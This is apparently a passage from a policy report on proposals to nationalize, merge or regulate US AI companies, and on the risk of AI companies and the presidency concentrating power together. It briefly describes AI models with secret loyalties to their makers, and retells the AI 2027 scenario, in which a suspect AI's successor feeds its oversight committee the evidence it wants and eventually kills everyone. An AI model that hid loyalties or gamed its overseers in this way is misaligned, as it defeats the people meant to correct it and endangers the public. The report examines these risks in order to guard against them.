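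By September, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were both calling for more government oversight, though neither mentioned nationalization, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026). Karp suspected that they wanted the state to take over their legal liabilities, such as copyright claims, and to steady their finances against cheaper rivals. Palantir has its own interest in how the government buys AI, but his suspicion is reasonable, because a company that expects to lose lawsuits or run short of money has good reason to want the government as a partner.

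In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders argued in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI companies had trained their systems on humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. He proposed a one-time tax of 50% of the largest companies' stock. The government would vote its shares and have equal representation on each board, so that it could "block decisions that hurt our citizens". His office announced the bill on 18 June in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

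In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, the law professor Reuven Avi-Yonah (2026) explains that the tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Each year the fund would spend 5% of its value on direct payments to Americans and on things such as health care, education and housing. If the fund were worth $7 trillion, that would be $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 per person.

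The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, argued that the plan would violate the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, whose research Sanders drew on, call the levy a tax. They pointed out in an article for the LPE Project that in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The case helps show that people can owe taxes in something other than cash, but it is much weaker evidence that taking half of a few companies is a tax.

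Trump raised his own idea on 5 June, days after Sanders's article appeared. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, according to Lichtenberg. Tom's Hardware reported in *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms* that Vice President JD Vance said Trump preferred "pre-distribution" to handing out cash. David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, disliked the whole approach. He called Sanders's version a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization, according to Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

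In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5% of its shares. At OpenAI's valuation the stake was worth about $42.6 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Divided among all Americans, that would be a one-time sum of about $125 each. The talks were very preliminary. Other companies were supposed to contribute shares too, but Tom's Hardware found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would take part.

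Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) argued that left and right wanted the same thing, since under either one Washington would seek "shares, seats, vetoes, and a cut of the upside." The government's 2025 stake in the chipmaker Intel partly supports this. But the size of the stake matters, because an owner with half the votes and half the board can block almost any decision, while a 5% shareholder can rarely outvote anyone.

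### Ackerman's case for seizure

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) argued that the government should take full ownership of the AI companies. He called AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs should not control. His evidence came largely from the industry. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and was still helping to build it. Ackerman wrote that outsiders cannot tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors, because they cannot see into the labs.

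Ackerman also attacked a draft bill from Anthropic under which regulators could block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion in damage. He described this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a product doesn't make smaller harms lawful. His stronger objection was that a company was helping to write the rule on when the government may stop it.

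Some readers thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he replied that the owners should get nothing. He did not want to repeat what France did in the 1980s, when it paid its industrialists huge sums as it nationalized their companies. He called the matter a "sovereignty question" and suggested using the Defense Production Act to settle it in the government's favor.

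Others on the left attached conditions. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) argued that the US should nationalize the two companies if investors lost faith in them. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly held that if taxpayers had to rescue the industry, they should own it afterwards. Waiting for a collapse would make the purchase cheaper and probably easier to defend in court, but it would do nothing about a company that is both dangerous and profitable, which is the case Ackerman worries about most.

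### Security, legitimacy and wealth

Aschenbrenner and Ackerman both compare AI to weapons of mass destruction, but Aschenbrenner wants intelligence agencies and the military deeply involved, while Ackerman complains that AI companies are already embedding themselves in the "Security State". *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, contrasts Aschenbrenner's consortium for national security with Sanders's stock tax. It considers both unlikely, and the tax much less likely than the consortium.

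These proposals differ because their supporters are trying to solve three different problems. One is theft by China, for which the remedy is guards, vetting and secrecy. A government can supply these under contract, whereas owning half of OpenAI's stock would not make the company's model weights harder to copy.

If the problem is that nobody elected Altman, someone accountable to the public needs the power to stop or overrule him. Regulators or the holder of a golden share could have that power. Avi-Yonah favours a golden share and says AI may need the kind of control, including over prices, that American governments once exercised over railways, power companies and other utilities. Neither remedy requires officials to run the research. Both would work better if legislators and the public could see what the companies were doing, but that openness conflicts with the secrecy needed for security.

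If the problem is that a few people will collect most of the wealth from AI, non-voting shares or an ordinary tax could address that without changing who controls AI. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) distinguishes two aims in Sanders's plan, democratic control and shared wealth. It supports both but prefers a different remedy.

Combining the two aims can also weaken both. Avi-Yonah notes that AI companies do not usually pay dividends, so a public fund would have to raise money by selling its shares. If Sanders's fund sold 5% of its holding every year, its half of each company would shrink to about 30% in ten years, along with the public's votes. The fund could use its votes to demand dividends instead, but that would press the companies to make money. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out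 that if the government took the stake OpenAI has offered, it would have a financial interest in whether to limit the release of the company's models. Officials might then approve a model they would otherwise have blocked.

### Voters and founders

The best argument for government control is that an elected government, unlike a founder, answers to voters. Sanders complained that a handful of billionaires were deciding the future with "virtually no democratic input". Truthdig's *The CEO and the Spy* makes a similar complaint about military and intelligence AI, which private companies can shield from public scrutiny. Aschenbrenner argued that societies settled the principle long ago when they put elected governments in charge of armies. He thought it far more radical to trust private chief executives with military power and hope they would be benevolent.

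The events partly support this. In November 2026 American voters took control of Congress away from the president's party, but they had no comparable way to remove Altman. A president can also lose office for reasons unrelated to AI, so he has to worry about people whom a chief executive can ignore.

This gives elected officials a claim to the final say over very powerful AI, but not necessarily a reason to run the laboratories. Voters also hold regulators to account indirectly, through the politicians who appoint them. And most of the people whom superintelligence would affect cannot vote in American elections. Aschenbrenner's answer was to bring in allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, and to share the peaceful benefits with other countries that agreed not to build their own superintelligence. Those other countries would have no vote on what the project did.

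Transferring AI to the state would not necessarily give voters control of it. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) warned that elites could keep control of AI under public ownership. To prevent this, Sanders's bill would give Congress and the Senate a part in choosing the commissioners. Ackerman's route has no such protection. The Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president, so Trump would have been in charge of the companies if the government had seized them in the autumn of 2026, as Ackerman wanted.

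## The view that a single government project would itself concentrate power

Some researchers object to putting any president in charge of the country's most advanced AI. They accept that company leaders should not have unchecked power over AGI, but they think merging AI projects into a single government project would give one person or a small group more of that power than any chief executive has now.

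The fullest analysis is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which calls itself a rough research note. It came out two weeks after the US-China commission called for a Manhattan Project-like programme. The paper compares one Western project with several on how hard developers would race, how concentrated power would become, and how well developers could protect their models from theft. Forethought's researchers found it "very unclear" whether merging the projects would be good or bad overall, but their best guess was that it would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

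### What a merger removes

Forethought thought that secret loyalties would probably be easier to install undetected in a single project than in one of several competing companies. If an OpenAI model secretly favoured OpenAI's chief executive, researchers at Anthropic might have the skill to notice and would have a commercial reason to say so. If Congress merged all the frontier AI companies into one national laboratory, with all their chips and researchers, both companies' staff would work for the same director and the laboratory would have no domestic rivals to expose it.

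A merger would also narrow access to AI. Companies sell their best models partly because customers will otherwise go to a competitor. A monopoly could reserve its best models for a few officials, and the courts, newspapers and opposition parties that might resist a power grab would have to use worse ones. Apart from the risk of a coup, Forethought's researchers objected that a monopoly has less incentive to share advanced AI, which they expected to give people far more ability to improve their own lives.

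Finally, a merger would tie AI more closely to the state. Forethought expected any AGI developer to work closely with the US government, but a president can supervise one project more closely than five. A project inside the executive branch would also give him direct control of AI, on top of his existing powers over the army, federal prosecutors and intelligence agencies. If he wanted AI to read the private messages of judges and legislators, he would no longer have to ask a company that might refuse, sue him or tell the press.

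How much a merger would add to the concentration of power depends on what would happen without one. If one company were going to leave all the others far behind, power would be concentrated anyway, and a merger would add less.

### An example with assumed numbers

Several projects also mean several leaders who might try to seize power. A calculation with assumed numbers illustrates why this matters, though nobody has measured the real values.

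If the leader of a single project had a 5% chance of attempting a power grab, and an attempt had an 80% chance of succeeding because nobody else had comparable AI, the chance of a successful power grab would be 4% (0.05 × 0.8).

In a hypothetical case with four independent projects, each leader has the same 5% chance of making an attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the chance that at least one leader succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.05*s*)⁴.

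| Chance that each attempt succeeds | Chance of a successful power grab with four projects |
|---|---|
| 80% | 15.1% |
| 40% | 7.8% |
| 20% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 2.0% |

Four projects are safer than one only if each attempt succeeds less than about 20% of the time. In other words, rivals have to cut a plotter's chances to about a quarter of what they would be in a single project, or to about an eighth if there are eight projects.

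Whether rivals could do that depends on how evenly matched they are. A leader with a quarter of the country's best AI would face three equally strong rivals as well as the government, so a chance of success below 20% seems plausible. But if his company were a year ahead of the others, he might have almost the same 80% chance as the head of a single project. The other companies would then offer little protection, and their three leaders might attempt the same thing once they caught up.

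Rivals might also lower each leader's 5% chance of trying, since people are less likely to attempt something they expect to fail. If that chance fell to 2%, four projects would be safer than one as long as fewer than about half of attempts succeeded.

The example is also about people who run AI projects, whereas a country has only one president however many projects it has. Splitting AI among four companies would probably make a power grab harder for that president, who would need help from companies that could refuse or warn the public. So the case against a merger is stronger for someone who mainly fears a power grab by a president than for someone who mainly fears one by a chief executive.

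The arithmetic leaves out collusion, theft and racing. Four leaders who plotted together would have roughly the power of one merged project. A foreign government or a criminal group could steal a model from whichever company had the worst security. Companies racing each other might skip the tests that would reveal a model's secret loyalty, or lose control of an AI system.

### The reply that racing companies are careless

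Supporters of a merger consider racing and theft the more serious dangers. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single project could set one threshold for pausing, with no domestic competitor to exploit the delay. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a merger might also make it easier to slow or halt American AI development, because the government would have fewer developers to coordinate. The same paper warns that a national project could fail in numerous ways, many of them catastrophic.

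Forethought's researchers agreed that a merger would probably reduce racing between Western developers, but doubted that the reduction would be large. Teams inside one project can race each other, and competition sometimes makes companies more careful. For example, a company may publish safety research to look more responsible than its rivals, or search their products for flaws.

They also thought it "pretty feasible" for regulation to control the bad effects of racing between Western projects. Two years later, that looks optimistic, because a voluntary accord and occasional interventions, such as the delay of GPT-5.6, are a poor substitute for a rule that binds every developer.

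The effect on the race with China is harder to predict, though Forethought's best guess was that the race would probably intensify. Pooling chips might give the US the lead that Aschenbrenner hoped to use partly for safety work. But China might respond by merging its own projects or by blockading Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. A merged project could also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And politicians who had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would find it harder to defend a pause.

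Forethought accepts that a single project's model weights would probably be harder to steal, because there would be fewer security systems to break into and the project would have more money and closer access to government expertise. But the project would also be a more tempting target. Forethought's researchers concluded that merging projects would do more to keep AI away from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying. They saw no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves, though they conceded that they were not security experts.

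Much depends on whether a catastrophe from misaligned AI or a dangerous concentration of power seems more likely. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they acknowledged was lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50% could agree with everything they wrote about power and still prefer a single project, if it would be more cautious. They listed this among the ways they might be wrong. They also acknowledged that they might be mistaken about security or regulation, that China might not speed up as much as they feared, and that somebody might yet design a single project with convincing protections against a coup. They were firmer in saying that nobody should feel very confident that a merger would be good.

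Some supporters of a merger argue that rising costs, one developer's runaway lead or national security will eventually produce a single project anyway, so the government should build a good one early. Forethought was unconvinced, arguing that if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, a second developer could take half the market and still cover its costs. To stop a leader from pulling away, the government could make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best one. National security does not require a monopoly, since the Pentagon already buys weapons from several private contractors.

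### Designs for a safer single project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralized US AGI project less dangerous if one happens, without taking a position on whether it should. Her main proposal is a civilian board of technical experts, based partly on the board that oversees America's nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members of that board, the Senate confirms them, and no party can hold more than three seats. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, but Congress would give the new one the power to forbid actions. A supermajority would have to approve each major step, such as training a new model, using it inside the project or connecting it to additional systems.

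She would also give ordinary staff some power. Any member of a technical team could halt a training run at once, but longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. Employees could challenge a decision through a representative who kept their names secret. A special inspector general would audit the project.

Most of this would guard against accidents and recklessness. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the wider risks of power concentration outside the scope of her paper, but says the project should prepare for a coup by its own members, which might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention.

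Several of her measures would help against someone like the fictional Dr Reeves, who turns a national project's AI against the president. He would need the board's permission to connect a new model to military networks, and an engineer who noticed a hidden loyalty could stop the training run. These protections depend on human staff, whom Reeves replaces with AI, but she also wants firm limits on AI systems' authority and on how much they can speed up the research.

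The same measures would do less against the president. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to stick to judging technical safety as far as possible, and to leave decisions about the strategic use of AI to others. A model that carried out the president's orders, including illegal ones, might pass every test of whether its developers could control it. She does mention power concentration as a risk for which the board could set a limit, and Congress could require proof that the model would refuse illegal orders. But military intervention is a weak last resort against a president plotting to seize power, because the president commands the military.

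Forethought suggested limiting the project to initial training and safety tests. The project could then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The law could also bar it from lobbying, buying advertisements or investing in media companies. These measures would restore some of the competition that a merger removes. But a monopoly, unlike a company with competitors, would not lose customers if it withheld its best models, so somebody would have to be strong enough to make it follow the rules. Forethought's researchers had seen no plan that came close to solving this problem.

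### Sabotage from abroad

A foreign rival might be able to stop a national project even if nobody at home could. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* to argue against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that China would try to stop the US from building AI that could overpower it. It could start with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres.

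They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each country can disable the other's project, so neither gains by rushing for a decisive lead. Threatening sabotage also takes far fewer resources than trying to win the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also opposes a race but argues that this kind of deterrence could lead to military escalation.

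This argument is mostly about a country trying to dominate the world, and it could apply to private companies as well as a government project. But a national project would probably provoke China more, because it would make the government's intentions obvious and put the most important work in fewer places.

Deterrence might also restrain an American leader who needed much better AI to seize power at home, because China would have its own reasons to stop him from getting it. But deterrence would do little against a president who already had the AI he needed, since China would have no obvious reason to risk a war to stop him from using it to spy on Congress.

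### Leaving AI with companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies keep building AGI and that people and governments everywhere, including in rival countries, be able to buy shares in them. The host government would set safety rules and could block dangerous products, but it would promise not to seize the companies. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo" and says he does not hold the proposal with great conviction.

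The main attraction of Bostrom's proposal for someone worried about power grabs is that a dangerous plan would need both the company and the government to agree. The company could refuse to build what the president wanted, and the government could block a release that the chief executive wanted. Bostrom also prefers property law to a new institution, because courts have long experience with it and many powerful people would lose money if a government ignored it. He suggests putting data centres in several countries to make seizure even harder.

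Bostrom also disputes that a national project would be more democratic. It would leave out 95.8% of the world's population, and even Americans might have little say, since only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the original Manhattan Project. He compares the two arrangements using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). A project that all Americans owned equally would score about 0.96 worldwide. He estimates that share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly better but still extremely unequal.

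His proposal does not specify how many companies there should be. In his example of a single company, the government hinders that company's competitors and lets the company buy them, which would remove the rivals that Forethought relies on. He also imagines several classes of shares, with up to 1,000 votes per share in the top class. Founders could receive some of these top-class shares, so a founder might control a company that millions of people own. A legal right to control a company may also not be enough to control it in practice, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023.

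Forethought's own *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favours a monopoly, provided that more than one country controls it. The paper argues that most of the gains would come from an international project that was the only one building AGI and that stopped the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. Its model is Intelsat, an organisation that many governments set up to run communications satellites. Foreign partners could object to an American president's orders without fearing for their jobs. Bostrom thinks such projects would take a long time to negotiate and would struggle to keep secrets if they recruited from nearly 200 countries.

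Adam Thierer, who writes on technology policy for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes any government ownership. In June 2026 he argued that officials responsible for an industry end up protecting its existing companies. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate American air routes and fares. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter appointed to run it, found the problem so deep-rooted that he helped abolish the agency.

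Thierer's concern about speech is closer to the concern about power grabs. Officials with a stake in an AI company could press it to change what its models tell people about politics. He notes that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war. If several independent companies offer AI models, people can compare their answers, and an official who wants to suppress a fact has to pressure every company.

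He also shows that the government can gain influence without owning much. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open. So the 5% stake that OpenAI reportedly offered the government could bring more influence than its size suggests.

Thierer and Forethought both want several developers, but they disagree about how to keep them. Thierer opposes licensing and mandatory reviews, whereas Forethought suggests that companies might need a central body's approval before training much more capable AI. Forethought's approach gives officials a power they could abuse. Thierer's approach depends on competition surviving without help, although rising training costs could leave only one or two companies able to build the best models.

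Thierer quotes David Sacks's warning that nationalization would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward". If Sacks is right that the fusion has already begun, a president may meet less resistance than one would expect from the number of separate companies.

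## The view that the danger is companies and the executive branch acting together

Sacks's warning about fusion was an argument against public ownership. Others think company leaders and the executive branch could fuse even if the government owned no shares. In their view, the worst case is a chief executive and a president working together, because nobody with power over the AI would then have a reason to object.

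People who fear chief executives usually hope that the government will restrain them, while people who fear presidents hope that companies will refuse dangerous requests. Bostrom's proposal to leave AI with companies relies on both hopes. If each side would accept one dangerous plan in ten (an invented figure) and they judge independently, one in a hundred would get past both. If their leaders want the same things, both sides would mostly accept the same plans, and close to one in ten would go ahead, almost as many as with only one check.

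The leaders don't have to share goals, because they can trade. A president might want AI that reads his opponents' messages, while a company might want electricity for its data centres and protection from state laws. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rose Hadshar imagined AI companies, chip suppliers and their host governments becoming far more capable than everyone else. They would do each other favours in return for being left to carry on. Elections would continue, but biased AI would help parties pick candidates the technology companies liked. A company whose interests differ from the president's may also go along with him because he can hurt it.

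Hadshar added that if AI stopped improving now, she would expect only the moderate concentration of power familiar from history. So this view could be right even if the deals that companies made with the Trump administration in 2025 weren't part of a plot, because the worry is that the same people could soon be making deals over much better AI.

### Gifts to the president

Trump's inauguration in January 2025 raised $239 million, more than twice as much as his first, according to Al Arabiya's *Trump inauguration raised record $239 million* (2025). Amazon and Meta each gave at least $1 million. Altman, until then a Democratic donor, gave $1 million of his own money and said Trump would "lead our country into the age of AI" (Fortune, 2024). The AI search company Perplexity also gave $1 million, and one of its executives told GZERO Media that he wanted the company to "be a good partner to the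 administration" (*AI companies splash the cash around for Trump's inauguration fund*).

Donors to Trump's inaugural committee gained access to the incoming president, and the committee could spend their money almost as it liked because the law made it report its donors but not its spending. Even its list of donations is unreliable. NOTUS's *Major Corporations Reported Bigger Donations to Trump's Inauguration Than His Committee Disclosed* found that Amazon and Microsoft later told Congress they had given far more than the committee had reported.

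Technology companies had paid for inaugurations before, but never so unanimously, according to GZERO Media. The gifts are weak evidence of an alliance, though. A million dollars was about 0.4% of the total raised, and The Daily Beast pointed out that Trump went on to impose tariffs and start trade wars despite his corporate donors' gifts. Meta's million looks more like an attempt to protect itself, since Trump had earlier threatened to jail its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for life, as Fortune (2024) recalled at the time.

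Some later gifts were much larger. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports Trump and can accept unlimited sums. Google and Meta helped pay for the new White House ballroom, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Large political donations are legal and common in the United States, but it seems unusual for a company's president to give so much to a committee supporting a sitting president while the company needs that president's help with electricity, permits and contracts.

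### Stargate and the AI Action Plan

Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day in office. Altman, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank appeared with him. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. The initial funders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. The data centres would serve only OpenAI, and construction had already begun in Texas, according to Data Center Dynamics.

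Trump therefore got credit for a privately funded project that had started without him. OpenAI got his public backing and, as Fortune (2025) reported, a promise of executive orders to secure enough energy. Unlike most political announcements of private factories, this one included a prediction about AGI. Son told the audience that it was coming "very, very soon" and that artificial superintelligence would follow, according to Just Security.

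Not all of the president's allies supported the project. Elon Musk, who was then the public face of DOGE and owned a rival company, xAI, wrote on X the next day that Stargate's backers did not have the money. Trump still backed OpenAI's plan.

The companies had a more formal way to influence policy when the White House invited public comments for its AI Action Plan, which it published in July 2025. OpenAI asked for federal protection from state AI laws, the freedom to train on copyrighted work, and faster construction. Anthropic asked for stricter controls on chip exports and for government testing of models that might threaten national security. Both got some of what they wanted. The plan included quicker permits for data centres and less federal AI money for states with burdensome AI rules, but it did not settle the copyright question. It also included government evaluation of frontier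 models and better enforcement of export controls.

This was ordinary lobbying, and more open than most, because anyone could comment and read what the companies had written. Overlap between their requests and the final plan doesn't prove that the companies shaped it, since the administration had its own reasons to build quickly. The government gained a less ordinary kind of influence over what the companies built. Under the plan, agencies were to buy language models only from developers whose systems were free of "top-down ideological bias", and officials would decide what counted as bias. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, notes that the plan applies mainly to government. But a purchasing rule for agencies can change what a company builds for everyone, because training a separate model for one customer is expensive.

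### Contracts, cheap licences and army commissions

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The combined maximum of $800 million was less than 0.1% of the defence budget. The companies gained experience of military work and a chance at larger contracts, and the Pentagon gained four suppliers, which made it hard for any one of them to dictate terms. Using several suppliers is normal procurement, and it protects the state against an ambitious chief executive better than it protects the public against an ambitious president, who can drop a company that refuses him and use the other three.

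The General Services Administration, which buys supplies for federal agencies, then arranged licences at token prices. OpenAI and Anthropic charged $1, Google 47 cents and xAI 42 cents. In September, companies and other organisations also pledged free AI training and resources for students, teachers and parents, according to the White House's *Major Organizations Commit to Supporting AI Education* (2025). Software companies often give products away to win paying customers later, but the scale was new because a company could make its model available to a whole department for $1 or less. An agency that rebuilds its work around one model may find it hard to switch when the price goes up.

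In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in the reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI and by then an adviser to the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The Army wanted technical advice, and the executives gained prestige and a close view of what their likely customer needed. The Army had done something similar in 1942, when it made William Knudsen, the head of General Motors, a lieutenant general to speed up weapons production, but the country was then fighting a world war. Four part-time advisers can't do much to help a coup. But their position is awkward, because officers must obey the president's lawful orders and their companies may one day have to refuse the same president's requests.

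### Shares, export fees and state laws

In August 2025 the government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion, most of it grants that Intel had won under earlier programmes but not yet received. Two weeks before, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, and the deal ended his attacks. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It had bought shares in banks and carmakers during the 2008 financial crisis, but turning promised grants into shares was new. Intel doesn't train frontier models, so the deal matters here mostly as an example of how Trump bargains with companies.

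The agreement with Nvidia departed further from normal practice. Nvidia agreed in August to give the government 15% of its revenue from selling H20 chips in China in exchange for export licences. In December Trump said it could also sell the more powerful H200 there if the government received 25%. Officials are supposed to grant or refuse these licences on security grounds, but a share of the sales gives the government a financial reason to approve them. The US Constitution also forbids taxes on exports.

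The amounts are too small to make the state dependent on the industry. If Nvidia sold $20 billion of H20 chips a year in China, the government's 15% would be $3 billion, or roughly 0.06% of federal revenue. Hadshar compared a future government that relies on AI income to states that rely on oil. She put oil's share of revenue at about 30% in Norway, which has stayed democratic, and about 70% in the Gulf monarchies.

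The order against state AI laws is better evidence for the fusion view than either chip deal. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. AI companies stood to gain relief from rules they disliked, and Trump gained more control over AI policy. Businesses regularly ask Congress to replace fifty state rules with one national rule, but Trump was using lawsuits and funding threats to pursue what Congress had refused. State legislatures are also one of the few checks on AI that neither the president nor the companies control. But the order couldn't repeal their laws, and the states could defend them in court.

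### Which companies held back

Anthropic kept more political distance from the administration than the other companies did, but it competed for the same government business. It didn't announce a gift to the inauguration, it opposed the ban on state AI laws, and it supported a California bill that required large AI developers to publish their safety plans. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group backing candidates who favour AI regulation.

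| Company | Gift to the 2025 inauguration | July 2025 Pentagon contract | Token price for federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 million, from Altman personally | Up to $200 million | $1 |
| Google | $1 million | Up to $200 million | 47 cents |
| xAI | None announced | Up to $200 million | 42 cents |
| Anthropic | None announced | Up to $200 million | $1 |
| Meta | $1 million | None | Free (Meta already gave its Llama models away) |

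Anthropic gave nothing to the inauguration and got the same contract as Google, while Meta gave $1 million and got none, so the table doesn't suggest that gifts bought contracts. The table also omits the largest political tie, which was Musk's. He had spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump. The two men quarrelled in public in June 2025, and Trump threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies. A month later xAI won its Pentagon contract. In September 2026, TPM, a political news site, described Musk standing next to the president as Trump proclaimed an "Era of Super Intelligence".

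Trump and Musk fell out over a budget bill, so allies like them might also fall out over a power grab, and one of them might warn the public. But the two were soon cooperating again, and the threat to Musk's contracts showed other executives that they could lose government business if they quarreled with the president.

### Joint control in *AI 2027*

The most detailed picture of companies and government running advanced AI together is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025.

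In the scenario, people who might object lose their influence one group at a time. A Pentagon contract requires OpenBrain's staff to hold security clearances, and the company sidelines or fires those who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they will talk to the press. Rival companies call for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but the president already supports OpenBrain. The White House then drafts a plan to seize the rivals' data centres under the Defense Production Act and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

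In the AI 2027 scenario, a whistleblower reveals in October 2027 that OpenBrain's newest AI may be misaligned. Officials also worry that the company has become too powerful, so they amend its contract to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. They consider replacing the chief executive but give up after employees protest, much as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. At this point the committee is meant to be a check on the company. But both groups on it fear losing a two-month lead over China, and in one ending the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the suspect AI. That AI's successor learns what evidence the committee likes to see and supplies it, and eventually AI kills everyone.

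In AI 2027's other ending, alignment succeeds, but a committee that nobody elected for the purpose ends up in charge of the world. The government merges the leading projects, brings in outside researchers and gets a superintelligence that does what it is told. According to a summary on the AI 2027 website, it is loyal to senior OpenBrain and government officials, "giving them power over the fate of humanity".

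By April 2025, before the Pentagon contracts and the chip deals, some researchers had already worked out how oversight could turn into partnership, though a story can't show that any of this is likely. The scenario also relies on one company being far ahead. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) contrasts this with the race at the start of 2026. With several strong companies, a president who wanted a partnership would have to bring in most of them, or be confident that the rest couldn't stop him.

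### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They agreed that every company training frontier models should monitor them for dangerous abilities, misalignment and unintended hacking. An internal team, and then an outside auditor, should check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

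This is almost the reverse of the committee in *AI 2027*, because no government official has a seat. The companies choose their own auditors, and Trump told reporters that they should police themselves. He called the Accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements. Trump could say that he had dealt with AI safety, and the companies avoided regulation for the time being, although some of their leaders had been asking to be regulated.

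An outside auditor could help against a power grab by discovering a secret loyalty in a model. But the four layers aren't designed to stop a president and a chief executive who agree on what the model should do. The auditor reports to the company's directors, who don't have to publish its findings.

Leading AI companies had already made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, under President Biden, as recorded in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Biden announced at the same time that he was preparing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation. The 2026 Accord allows for laws "over time", but Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

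The promises may still have some legal force. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a company that breaks them could face a case for unfair or deceptive practices. Agencies could also write the Accord's terms into their contracts. The Federal Trade Commission usually brings deception cases at the federal level, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced five days after the signing.

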